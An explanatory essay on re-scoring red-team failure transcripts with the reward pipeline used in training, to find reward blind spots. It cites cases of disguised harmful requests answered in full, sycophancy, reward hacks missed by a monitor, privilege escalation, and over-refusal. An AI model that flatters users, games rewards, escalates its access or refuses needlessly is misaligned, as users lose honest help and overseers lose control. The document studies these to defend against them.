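# Re-scoring red-team failure transcripts with the reward model used in training

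## What re-scoring asks, and how reward signals train a model

Re-scoring is a check on how a language model was trained. Developers train chat models partly by scoring their responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weak points, sometimes get a harmful response from it. The developer can then use the scoring system from training to compare that response with an acceptable one to the same prompt. If the harmful response scores higher, training was pushing the model towards responses like it.

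OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics that was phrased like an engineering exercise, giving details a person could act on. When another prompt asked for the same information in words that hinted more at misuse, o3 refused in a single sentence. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) attributes the difference to refusal training, in which developers sort prompts into safe and unsafe by their apparent intent, and the model learns to comply fully with the safe ones and refuse the rest. A dangerous request that shows no bad intent therefore gets a full answer.

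To fix this, the team needs to know whether the reward used in training scored answers like that one above a safe reply, which the transcript doesn't show. The explanation from Yuan and colleagues suggests that it may have. A grader that checks only whether the model refused when the prompt called for refusal would mark the full answer as correct, and might well mark a guarded, partial answer as a failure to help. Running both replies through o3's old reward would test this. The test might instead show that the reward scored the guarded reply higher all along. The problem may then be that the training prompts included too few disguised requests for the model to learn to answer them safely, in which case the team should change the prompts and leave the reward alone.

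### Why a fault in the reward outlasts a patch

Developers can usually stop a bad output quickly by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's message), filtering the outputs, or training the model a little more on the exact prompts the red-teamers found. These fixes don't change the reward, so if the next training run uses the same reward, it will push the model towards the same kind of answer again, probably on prompts nobody has tested.

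OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest published example, which concerns a harmless habit. The company's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Staff compared how the reward signals scored training outputs that contained those words and outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

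OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal from training. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, so the company added an instruction to its coding product's prompt to reduce this. The habit probably did not reach GPT-5.5 through the reward alone. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs later become training examples. A faulty reward can therefore keep doing damage for a while after it is removed, which is another reason to find it early.

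### How scores train a policy

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every response it could write. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning stage for ChatGPT. The developer gives the policy a prompt, lets it write responses, and rates each response with the reward signals. The developer then updates the policy to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, and repeats the process.

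In a small academic example, *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open models of seven and eight billion parameters for 300 steps. Each step drew 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 76,800 scored responses per run. Nobody wrote out the right answers, which is the main difference from fine-tuning on examples, where the model learns to reproduce a fixed text token by token. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method's reward signal applies to the response as a whole, so a dangerous answer that is also clear, well organised and on topic gets a single score covering all of those qualities.

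That number usually combines several components. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities it tries to capture in its reward signals, and says that their relative weights shape the resulting model. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So a component can score a response correctly and still be outweighed by the others. Re-scoring therefore needs the training reward, which is the full number that training optimised after the developer had combined all the components.

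By 2026, training may also involve more than one reward score. Lambert describes recipes in which developers train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train a final model to match them. He counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A harmful habit in the final model could therefore come from a reward used to train only one of the specialists.

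### Three kinds of reward signal

The preference model, also called a reward model, is the oldest of the three reward signals in common use. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a model to give the chosen response a higher score. It is normally a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, with no explanation. Sodhi, Li and colleagues write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that such models, trained on millions of human judgments, can learn behaviours their developers do not fully understand. They searched for written criteria that would reproduce the scores of one preference model, trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The criteria they found rewarded accepting the user's premise and penalised over-caution. A response that complies with a disguised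 harmful request might score well on both, though the study did not test that. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had earlier found, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), that the preference model behind Claude 2 sometimes scored flattering falsehoods above the truth.

A rule-based grader scores a response by checking it against written rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the response, and a weighted sum of the answers is added to a preference model's score.

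An AI judge is a language model or classifier whose output is used as the reward. Lee and colleagues used a commercial judge called Jev, which returns the probability that a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. On harmful prompts, their basic reward was one minus that probability, so a response with a 3% probability earned 0.97. They note that automated judges are increasingly replacing human labels in safety training, in large part because they cost less.

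In practice, rewards often combine these kinds. Yuan and colleagues replaced refusal training with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with the safety policy. In an invented example, a detailed harmful answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.1 earns 0.09, while a polite redirection with helpfulness 0.5 and safety 1 earns 0.5. If the safety scorer misses the disguise and gives the harmful answer 0.8, that answer earns 0.72. It then outscores the redirection because of its higher helpfulness score, which was correct.

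### What a preference score means

Most preference models rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a person picks response A over response B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, a line of algebra turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

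where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 0.4 gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%, so the model predicts that people would split roughly six to four. A difference of 3 gives 1 / (1 + 0.05), about 95%. If B is ahead by 0.4 instead, A's chance falls to 40%.

Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that the constant can differ between prompts. People compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine whether one prompt's scores should be higher or lower than another's.

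The useful quantity is therefore the score gap, which is the score of a safe response minus the score of the harmful response to the same prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful response to one prompt scores 5.0 and a harmless response to another prompt scores −1.0. Those two scores don't show whether the preference model made a mistake. If the best safe response to the first prompt scores 8.0, the model has ranked that pair correctly and by a wide margin.

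An AI judge's score of 0.97 is meaningful by itself because it is a probability of harm. But training still depends on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, for a reason unrelated to Bradley-Terry.

### From the score to the trained model

Developers rarely let the policy chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

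average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, r(x, y) is the training reward for that response, and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. It is zero when they agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would seldom write. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less free to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

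This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the trained model's probability of writing y in answer to x is the reference model's probability, multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β. Z(x) is the sum of that product over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate. Luckily a comparison does not need it, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

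π(safe) / π(harmful) = π_ref(safe) / π_ref(harmful) × exp(score gap / β)

Any constant added to all the scores for that prompt cancels too, whichever kind of signal produced them.

This example also uses invented numbers. There are only two possible responses, and the reference model writes the safe one 99% of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores the harmful response 0.4 higher than the safe one. After training, the harmful response rises from 1% to about 2% if β is 0.5, but to about 36% if β is 0.1. The result depends on the reference model as well as on β. If the reference model wrote the harmful response 99% of the time, and the reward model correctly scored the safe one 0.4 higher, the trained model would still write the harmful response about 64% of the time with β at 0.1.

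Real runs do not reach this solution, so the formula is not a forecast. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their main experiments. At that value, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e^400, a number with 174 digits, and 300 steps of training produce a far smaller change. The formula does show which direction the reward pushes on a pair, and how hard it pushes relative to the penalty.

### The steps of an audit

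The order of work follows from all this.

1. Recover the score. The team has to find the training reward itself, with the same versions of the components and the same weights. The raw output of the preference model is the wrong number if training added a safety term to it.

2. Build the pairs. Each one starts from a failure transcript, the recorded prompt or conversation with the harmful response that red-teaming drew from the policy. Beside it goes a safe alternative to the same prompt, close enough in length and polish that the harm is the main difference left. The team also needs control pairs, whose right answer it already knows, such as a harmless request with a good answer and a needless refusal. A reward that scores every refusal highly would do splendidly on the harmful pairs and fail these.

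3. Measure. For each pair, subtract the harmful response's score from the safe one's. A negative gap is a ranking error. One error could be a fluke of wording, so the team needs enough pairs to estimate how often errors occur and how large they are, along with the uncertainty in both.

4. Interpret. If ranking errors cluster in one class of harmful response, say technical answers to requests with no stated purpose, the reward has a blind spot there and needs repair before anyone trains on it again. If the safe replies win by clear margins, suspicion moves to the reference model, the size of β, or a shortage of such prompts in training.

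## Recovering the score that training actually used

The saved preference model is only one part of the system that produced the training reward. Other code formats the conversation, chooses which parts of the response to pass on, runs any other graders, combines their outputs and rescales the result. If a team scores a failure transcript with the saved model alone, the score gap it computes may have the wrong sign. The team has to rebuild the whole pipeline as it was when the policy learned the behaviour. Without access to the pipeline, it has to use a proxy reward model, which supports weaker conclusions.

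### Which version training used

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes in unusual detail how the reward models changed during training. Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, improved its reward models as the data came in, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It kept replacing the reward models because their accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's responses change. The last copy is probably the easiest to find later, but it may correctly rank a pair of responses that an earlier copy got wrong. Re-scoring with the last copy would then wrongly indicate that the reward had not caused the failure.

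To find out when the behaviour emerged, the team can run the failing prompt on saved checkpoints of the policy and look for the point at which harmful responses become common. The reward model in use just before that point is the one to load.

Even this can miss the source of bad behavior. For most versions, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the policy generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring ones. After the third version, Meta also included top answers from all earlier rounds, so a late version could learn from an answer chosen by a much older reward model. Meta ran rejection sampling only on its largest model and trained the smaller ones on that model's top answers. Bad behavior in a small model could therefore come from a score given to the large model's answer.

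### What the grader received

A chat template turns a conversation into one text, with markers for where each turn starts and who wrote it. A preference model usually computes its score at the last token, so a missing end marker can change the score. The template should come from the training code, since the default in a current software library may differ.

The system prompt is harder, because the one in a failure transcript is often not the one used in training. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday. Transcripts from that Saturday and early Monday could therefore come from the same model with different system prompts. The team should work out what text the grader would have received if the conversation had come up in training, and score that.

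A grader's verdict can depend on those instructions. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing a training monitor on known reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without properly doing the task. The monitor missed one hack because the prompt described the behaviour as permitted. Anthropic includes such "inoculation prompts" in training to stop bad habits from spreading to other situations. The monitor did not supply the reward, but an AI judge that did could be affected by the prompt in the same way. If the team re-scored the transcript without the inoculation prompt, the judge might give a low score to behaviour that it had rewarded in training.

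Reasoning models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and agents make tool calls, but the two reward models that Yuan and colleagues used for safe-completion training receive only the prompt and the final response. Including the reasoning when re-scoring would produce a score that wasn't used in training.

A developer can be mistaken about what its graders receive. Anthropic tries to keep chains of thought out of the reward, because training on them can make them less reliable as a guide to what a model intends. In its risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

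In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes revised estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026. The leak affected an estimated 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, but then found more. Reward code's access to the reasoning does not prove that the reasoning changed a score, since some reward code may ignore it. But a team that followed the official design and re-scored only the final answers from those tasks would have used the wrong input.

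Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the 8% leak by reading 100 random samples of the exact reward-model input. The chance that 100 samples would all miss it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For a leak of 0.2%, however, 100 samples would miss it about 82% of the time, and the team would need about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling each type of task separately helps when the leak is confined to a few of them.

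Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in random episodes and checks whether the reward changes by more than it does between repeated runs on the same input. The same test works for any other input the team is unsure about, such as the system prompt or the tool calls.

### Length penalties, clipping and scale

Developers often adjust a raw score before training on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference model scores a harmful answer of 900 tokens at 2.0 and a safe one of 300 tokens at 1.7. If training subtracted 0.001 per token, the scores become 1.1 and 1.4, so the safe answer ranks higher. The preference model still ranked the answers wrongly, but the length penalty reversed that ranking before the scores were used to train the policy.

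Clipping can remove the difference between two scores. If training capped scores at 5, two answers with raw scores of 7 and 9 earned the same reward. Some settings called "clip" don't change the reward. *Llama 2* lists two, which instead limit how far a training step can move the policy.

Normalisation usually keeps two responses in the same order but changes the gap between their scores. Meta's reward models gave scores between 0 and 1, which Meta converted with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then "whitened", or shifted and rescaled to a standard average and spread. Suppose one pair of responses scores 0.98 and 0.90, and another scores 0.55 and 0.47. Both raw gaps are 0.08, but after the logit they are about 1.7 and 0.3, so the reward's push is more than five times as strong for the first pair. That push depends on the gap divided by β, so the team needs the gap in the units that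 training used. If the code whitened each batch separately, the team also needs the stored average and spread of that batch.

### How the combination rule changes the diagnosis

Meta trained one preference model for safety and another for helpfulness, because a single model can struggle to learn both. It also tagged prompts that might draw unsafe responses. Write R_s for the safety score of a response and R_h for its helpfulness score. The combined score R_c was

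R_c = R_s if the prompt had a safety tag, or if R_s < 0.15

R_c = R_h otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses caught by the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (its precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall). For the other 45%, the safety score counted only if the prompt had a tag.

In an invented example, a dangerous request is phrased as an engineering exercise, like the one that o3 answered in full. The harmful answer scores 0.30 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and the safe alternative scores 0.90 and 0.60. The last row of the table uses the rule from Yuan and colleagues, which multiplies each answer's two scores.

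| Score used | Safe alternative | Harmful answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| Helpfulness model alone | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 rule, prompt tagged | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| Llama 2 rule, prompt not tagged | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.54 | 0.255 | +0.285 |

The safety model ranks the pair correctly, and by a wide margin. But the request looks innocent, so nobody tagged it, and the harmful answer's safety score of 0.30 is above the threshold. The reward therefore comes from the helpfulness scores, which are higher for the harmful answer. A team that re-scored with the safety model alone would conclude that the reward was fine. One that used only the helpfulness model might retrain it, although it scored helpfulness correctly. Tagging such prompts is an easier fix. Raising the threshold above 0.30 would also work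 here, but it would catch more safe responses.

Letting the helpfulness model decide was less risky than it sounds, because Meta trained that model partly on safety comparisons. On the safety test set, it agreed with the human choice 62.8% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the safety model.

Another weakness of the rule is that it can compare one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score. Suppose a harmful answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14. This is below the threshold, so its reward is also 0.14. A curt refusal to the same prompt has a safety score of 0.98, which is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05. The harmful answer scores 0.09 higher even though the threshold correctly flagged it. These numbers are invented too, but the formula allows this result, and the safety model's scores alone would not reveal it.

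Multiplying the scores ranks the pair in the table correctly, but the curt refusal could still score lower than the harmful answer. The refusal would earn 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.049, while the harmful answer, if it had a helpfulness score of 0.85, would earn 0.14 × 0.85, or 0.119. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, each safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written policy, and the safety score measures compliance with that policy. The team therefore has to recover each prompt's category as well, since the safety model could check the answer to a misfiled prompt against the wrong rules. Where training adds scores instead, as when developers add a rule-based score to a preference score, the team needs the weights.

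GPT-4o's sycophancy shows how much reward weights can matter. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but this feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an example with invented numbers, the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the feedback signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the feedback signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer's total is 0.2 higher. At a weight of 0.8, its total is 0.1 lower, although the component scores are the same.

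OpenAI normally tests many small changes to training separately before combining them, and those separate tests can miss a shift in the balance between signals. It published no weights or scores, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse. Re-scoring pairs of honest and flattering answers with the old and new combined rewards would have shown whether the ranking had flipped.

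The rule can also differ between tasks in a single training run. After early internal use of Mythos Preview turned up worrying behaviour, Anthropic added environments that penalise actions such as privilege escalation, in which the model gives itself access it was not granted. These environments reward only avoiding the behaviour, because a reward for finishing the task might encourage the model to do the same thing covertly. An agent that takes a penalised action to finish a task could therefore score badly in one of these environments and well in another that rewards completion. If the failure transcript resembles both kinds of environment, the team should report both scores.

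### Scoring a conversation

Many attacks take several turns, so the team must decide which turns to score. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used a preference model to score 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. They scored each of the model's turns for harmlessness given everything before it, and considered both the average and the minimum as a summary of each attack. The choice made little difference to their results, and they used the minimum as a lower bound on the model's harmlessness.

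The choice can matter a great deal in a single transcript. Suppose four replies score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 1.5, again with invented numbers. The minimum is −2.1, the average is 0.25, and the last score is 1.5, so scoring only the last reply would miss the harm. This pattern is realistic, as Ganguli and colleagues show conversations in which a model went along with a harmful request at first and backed away later.

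The minimum helps find the bad turn, but it equals the training reward only if training used it. If training scored one reply at a time, the team should score the harmful reply and the safe alternative after the same conversation history and compare the two. The history must be the same because a preference model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt, and each turn has a different history. If training scored whole conversations, the safe version also needs a new ending, because the user's later messages respond to the harmful reply.

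In the same study, larger models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack, as measured by the preference model. But training had pushed these models to maximise that same preference model's scores, so higher scores are weak evidence that the larger models were safer. The red-teamers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size, though those ratings are noisy, and agreement was low when reviewers rated a sample of the attacks again.

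A model may also learn from turns that training should have ignored. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic describes training examples with planted misbehaviour, meant to teach the model only to report the misbehaviour afterwards. A bug gave every assistant turn full weight, so an early version of what became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 learned to misbehave as well. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before that point. The bug was in fine-tuning on examples, which uses no reward, so re-scoring could not have found the cause.

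### Checklist and reproduction test

Before scoring any pairs, the team should have:

- the reward checkpoints from the period when the behaviour appeared, and from any earlier round whose outputs training reused
- the exact grader input for a sample of each type of task
- the prompt's tags and policy category
- the combination code, with its weights and thresholds
- the length penalty, clipping limits and normalisation statistics
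- a record of which turns training scored or learned from.

The team can then test the rebuilt pipeline on a few hundred training samples with logged rewards. A fixed preference model should reproduce those rewards, apart from small rounding differences. An AI judge's scores may vary between runs, so the team should score each sample several times and check that the logged reward falls within the range of scores. If the judge's version has changed since training, the pipeline may be unable to reproduce the logged rewards.

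The team should look at individual mismatches even when the correlation is high. A pipeline that sends 5% of prompts through the wrong branch of a rule like Meta's would still produce scores that correlate well, and those prompts may be the ones that matter. If the mismatches occur mostly in long responses, a length penalty or truncated input is a likely cause. If they occur in one type of task, its grader probably received different input. A constant difference across all samples suggests a missing normalisation step.

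The team should check whether the log stored the reward before or after subtracting the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's probabilities at that point in training, so the team can't recompute it from the text alone.

The samples should include conversations similar to the failure transcript in length, tools and system prompt. If the logs contain none, a pass is little evidence that the pipeline will score the transcript correctly, and the policy may not have been trained on such conversations.

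## Building fair pairs of harmful and safe responses

The result depends on which texts the team scores with the rebuilt pipeline. If the harmful response is a 600-word numbered explanation and the safe alternative is one short sentence, a negative score gap may only mean that the reward favours long, tidy answers. A positive gap can also mislead, because some rewards favour every refusal, including refusals of harmless requests.

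### What to hold fixed

Both responses must answer the same prompt after the same conversation history. They should also match in language, format, approximate length and quality of writing, so that the main difference between them is whether the response does harm. Changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed is a different test, which helps to trace the cause of a failure.

A safe response can score below a harmful one because of a difference unrelated to safety, which can look like a ranking error. For example, if a red-teamer writes in Welsh and the policy gives a harmful answer in Welsh, an English refusal may score lower simply because it is in the wrong language. In a long conversation, a refusal that ignores the earlier turns may score lower because it reads like a reply to someone else.

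A style mismatch between the two responses can also hide an error in the reward model. Some attacks make the policy answer as a fictional character, or in odd spelling that slips past a filter. That style may lower the harmful response's score enough that a plain, well-written safe response easily beats it, even if the reward model would prefer the same harmful content in clean prose. The safe response should therefore use the same character and spelling. The team can also rewrite both responses in clean prose and score them as a second pair.

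The evidence is best for length and format. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, unrelated to harm, in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48, and a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") scored 4.47. A third text with the same mistake plus an extra clause at the end scored 4.66, so adding the clause raised the score by 0.19, far more than the 0.01 lost to the mistake.

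The full benchmark includes each correct and incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best public reward model tested, scored the better response higher 74.7% of the time when the styles matched, but only 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, when the worse response had the richer style. A team that compares long, formatted harmful answers with short refusals is testing its reward model under this hardest condition.

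Those figures combine chat, mathematics, code and safety. On safety alone, the same model averaged 95.7% over all the comparisons, so its accuracy on the hardest third cannot have been below about 87%. Style seems to overturn fewer rankings when one response plainly refuses and the other plainly complies. But the refusals came from GPT-4o and the harmful answers from an uncensored model with eight billion parameters, so better writing may have helped the refusals score higher. Disguised requests are also harder, because if the safe response is a partial answer, the two responses differ much less in content and style could more easily decide the ranking.

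Other reward models share this weakness. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public ones on response pairs where style and human preference conflict, taken from a large set of human votes. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 51%.

Reward models may learn some of this from the comparisons they train on. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in pairwise comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality.

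In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five features that can sway a reward model's score: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each. The models they tested favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. People often liked structure too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. The models disagreed with the majority more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness, because they favoured these features far more than people did.

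In a safety audit, these last two biases can work against each other. A harmful technical answer tends to be full of jargon, which could raise its score and produce a false ranking error. A safe answer often turns vague where the harmful one gives details, which could raise the safe answer's score and hide a real error. The safe alternative should therefore be specific and technical about whatever it covers.

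To control length, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes regenerating the response with the same model and settings and asking for a set number of words, to within 2%. Audits rarely need to be that strict. In the safety section of *RM-Bench*, the worse responses were on average 6% to 16% longer than the better ones in the same style.

### Where the safe alternative comes from

The main difficulty in building fair pairs is that training has already shaped the policy to score well on this reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to a certain kind of opening, a few headings and a warm last line, the policy has probably learned to write that way in both harmful and harmless responses. A safe response from another source lacks these features and may score lower because of style alone.

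In an invented example, the reward model gives the harmful response a score of 2.6 and a safe answer written by a person a score of 1.5. The safe answer scores 1.1 lower, so the team reports a ranking error. The policy's version of the same safe answer scores 3.1, which is 0.5 higher than the harmful response, so a pair that uses this version shows no error.

Reward models may also favour answers from related language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given language model ranked its answers slightly higher than other reward models did. The paper also found that training worked much better when the reward model and the policy came from the same family. A developer who matches them for this reason also gives the policy's outputs this ranking advantage.

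The best default for the safe response is another sample from the same policy. Many failures are intermittent, and if the policy answers safely only 5% of the time, 64 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one safe answer. If none is safe, the team can generate more samples with an added instruction to be careful, then leave that instruction out when scoring.

These samples are also biased, because training made low-scoring safe answers rarer, so the remaining ones probably scored well. The score gap may therefore favor the safe answers more than it did during training. The team can estimate the size of this effect with safe samples from the reference model and early checkpoints. It should also pick its samples before seeing any scores, because choosing the highest-scoring safe answer would bias the comparison further.

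The closest match to a harmful response is a minimal edit that keeps its opening, layout and tone but replaces the dangerous details with safe information. If the harmful version still scores higher, style is an unlikely explanation. But edits can leave gaps and awkward jumps, and artificial texts may be easier to tell apart than natural ones. When Malik and colleagues built their factual questions, they found that deliberate errors, produced by instructing the language model in a system prompt, were easier for reward models to catch than natural ones. Edited pairs might likewise overstate how well a reward model separates harmful responses from safe ones.

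People are the best judges of what a reply should say, especially where a standard refusal is not enough. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) gives the example of self-harm, where a reply should also show care for the person. But human-written text has the full style problem, so a reasonable compromise is for a person to decide the content and the policy to write the reply.

Another model can produce many responses quickly, but they may have the wrong style or simply be better written. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Malik and colleagues built factual items in two ways, one with all four responses from the same model and one with responses from several models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores from the two methods correlated above 0.85. This is reassuring for a general benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether the same holds for a policy scored by the reward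 model that trained it, since the policy has had thousands of steps to adapt.

If the team has to use outside texts, it can estimate how much the policy's style adds to its score. It takes harmless prompts, collects one answer from the policy and one from the outside source for each, and keeps the pairs that people consider equally good. The average difference in score is the estimate. If it is 1.5, a gap of −1.1 is weak evidence of a blind spot.

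### A ladder of safe alternatives

Removing the dangerous details from a response also makes it a less complete answer, so the two responses in a pair can't be exactly equal in helpfulness. The team can address this by scoring several safe alternatives that vary in helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues compared three types of response in their sycophancy study, and Mu and colleagues used sets of four completions in OpenAI's rule-based work.

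A workable ladder has these rungs:

- a curt refusal, which declines in one sentence and gives no reason
- a good refusal, which declines, explains briefly and points to something useful
- a safe answer, which helps properly with the legitimate part of the request and says what it leaves out.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale with five types of response: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Among the four types that held something back, the 480 participants liked partial compliance best. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. But the study's partial answers are deliberately vague and never mention that anything is missing. The safe answer in an audit should be open about what it omits, both for honesty and because vagueness may raise its score.

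*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) offers a five-level scale of refusal severity, which can be used to check that a text is on the intended rung. A level 3 response is a clear refusal with little explanation, while a level 5 response moralises or refuses nearby safe requests. A "good refusal" at level 4 or 5 is a poor one, and if the reward model scores it below the harmful response, its tone may be the reason. The scale is too coarse to separate the upper rungs, since level 2 covers both a refusal with a useful alternative and a partial answer.

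The reward model makes a ranking error whenever it scores the harmful response above a safe one, because even a curt refusal is better than a harmful response. The pattern of these errors, though, helps show what needs repair.

If the harmful response outscores only the curt refusal, the reward model may simply weight effort and completeness heavily. This is still dangerous if curt refusals were the only safe responses the policy wrote during training, because every comparison between a safe and a harmful response then pushed it towards harm.

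If the harmful response scores above both refusals but below the safe answer, the reward model correctly ranks the safe answer first. The policy may rarely have written such answers, in which case the team could teach it to with examples. Before doing so, the team should score a version of the harmful response edited just enough to make it safe, in case the original safe answer won only because it was more polished.

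If the harmful response beats every rung, and the texts match well in style, a blind spot is the most likely explanation.

The harmful response may also score below the refusals but above the safe answer. This suggests the reward favours refusal itself and gives little credit for safe help. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models undervalue partial compliance and often reinforce plain refusals. Such a reward would push the policy away from the answers that Yuan and colleagues wanted from safe-completion training, though it would not explain why the policy complied when it could have refused. A team that compared the harmful response only with refusals would not detect this problem.

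Testing a reward model on only one comparison per prompt also makes it look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter test, which a model passes only if it scores the best response above every worse response in a list. On harmlessness, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 75.9% of single pairs correctly but passed only 60.3% of the lists.

Each rung needs more than one text, since wording alone can change a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three good refusals score 0.4, 1.2 and 1.9, and the harmful response scores 1.5. The harmful response scores higher than two of the refusals but not the third, so a team that used only one refusal could have concluded either that the reward model prefers the harmful response or that it prefers refusing. *RewardBench 2* tests for a similar problem with questions that have many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.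 A reward model does well on this test if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Rewriting and its side effects

Matching texts by hand is slow. Asking a language model to make the harmful response safe and change nothing else is faster, but the model usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change.

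To show how this distorts results, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. One misspelt review scored −7.6, and its rewritten version, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Almost all of that 2-point difference was probably due to the spelling, but in a simple before-and-after comparison it would look like the effect of the opening vowel.

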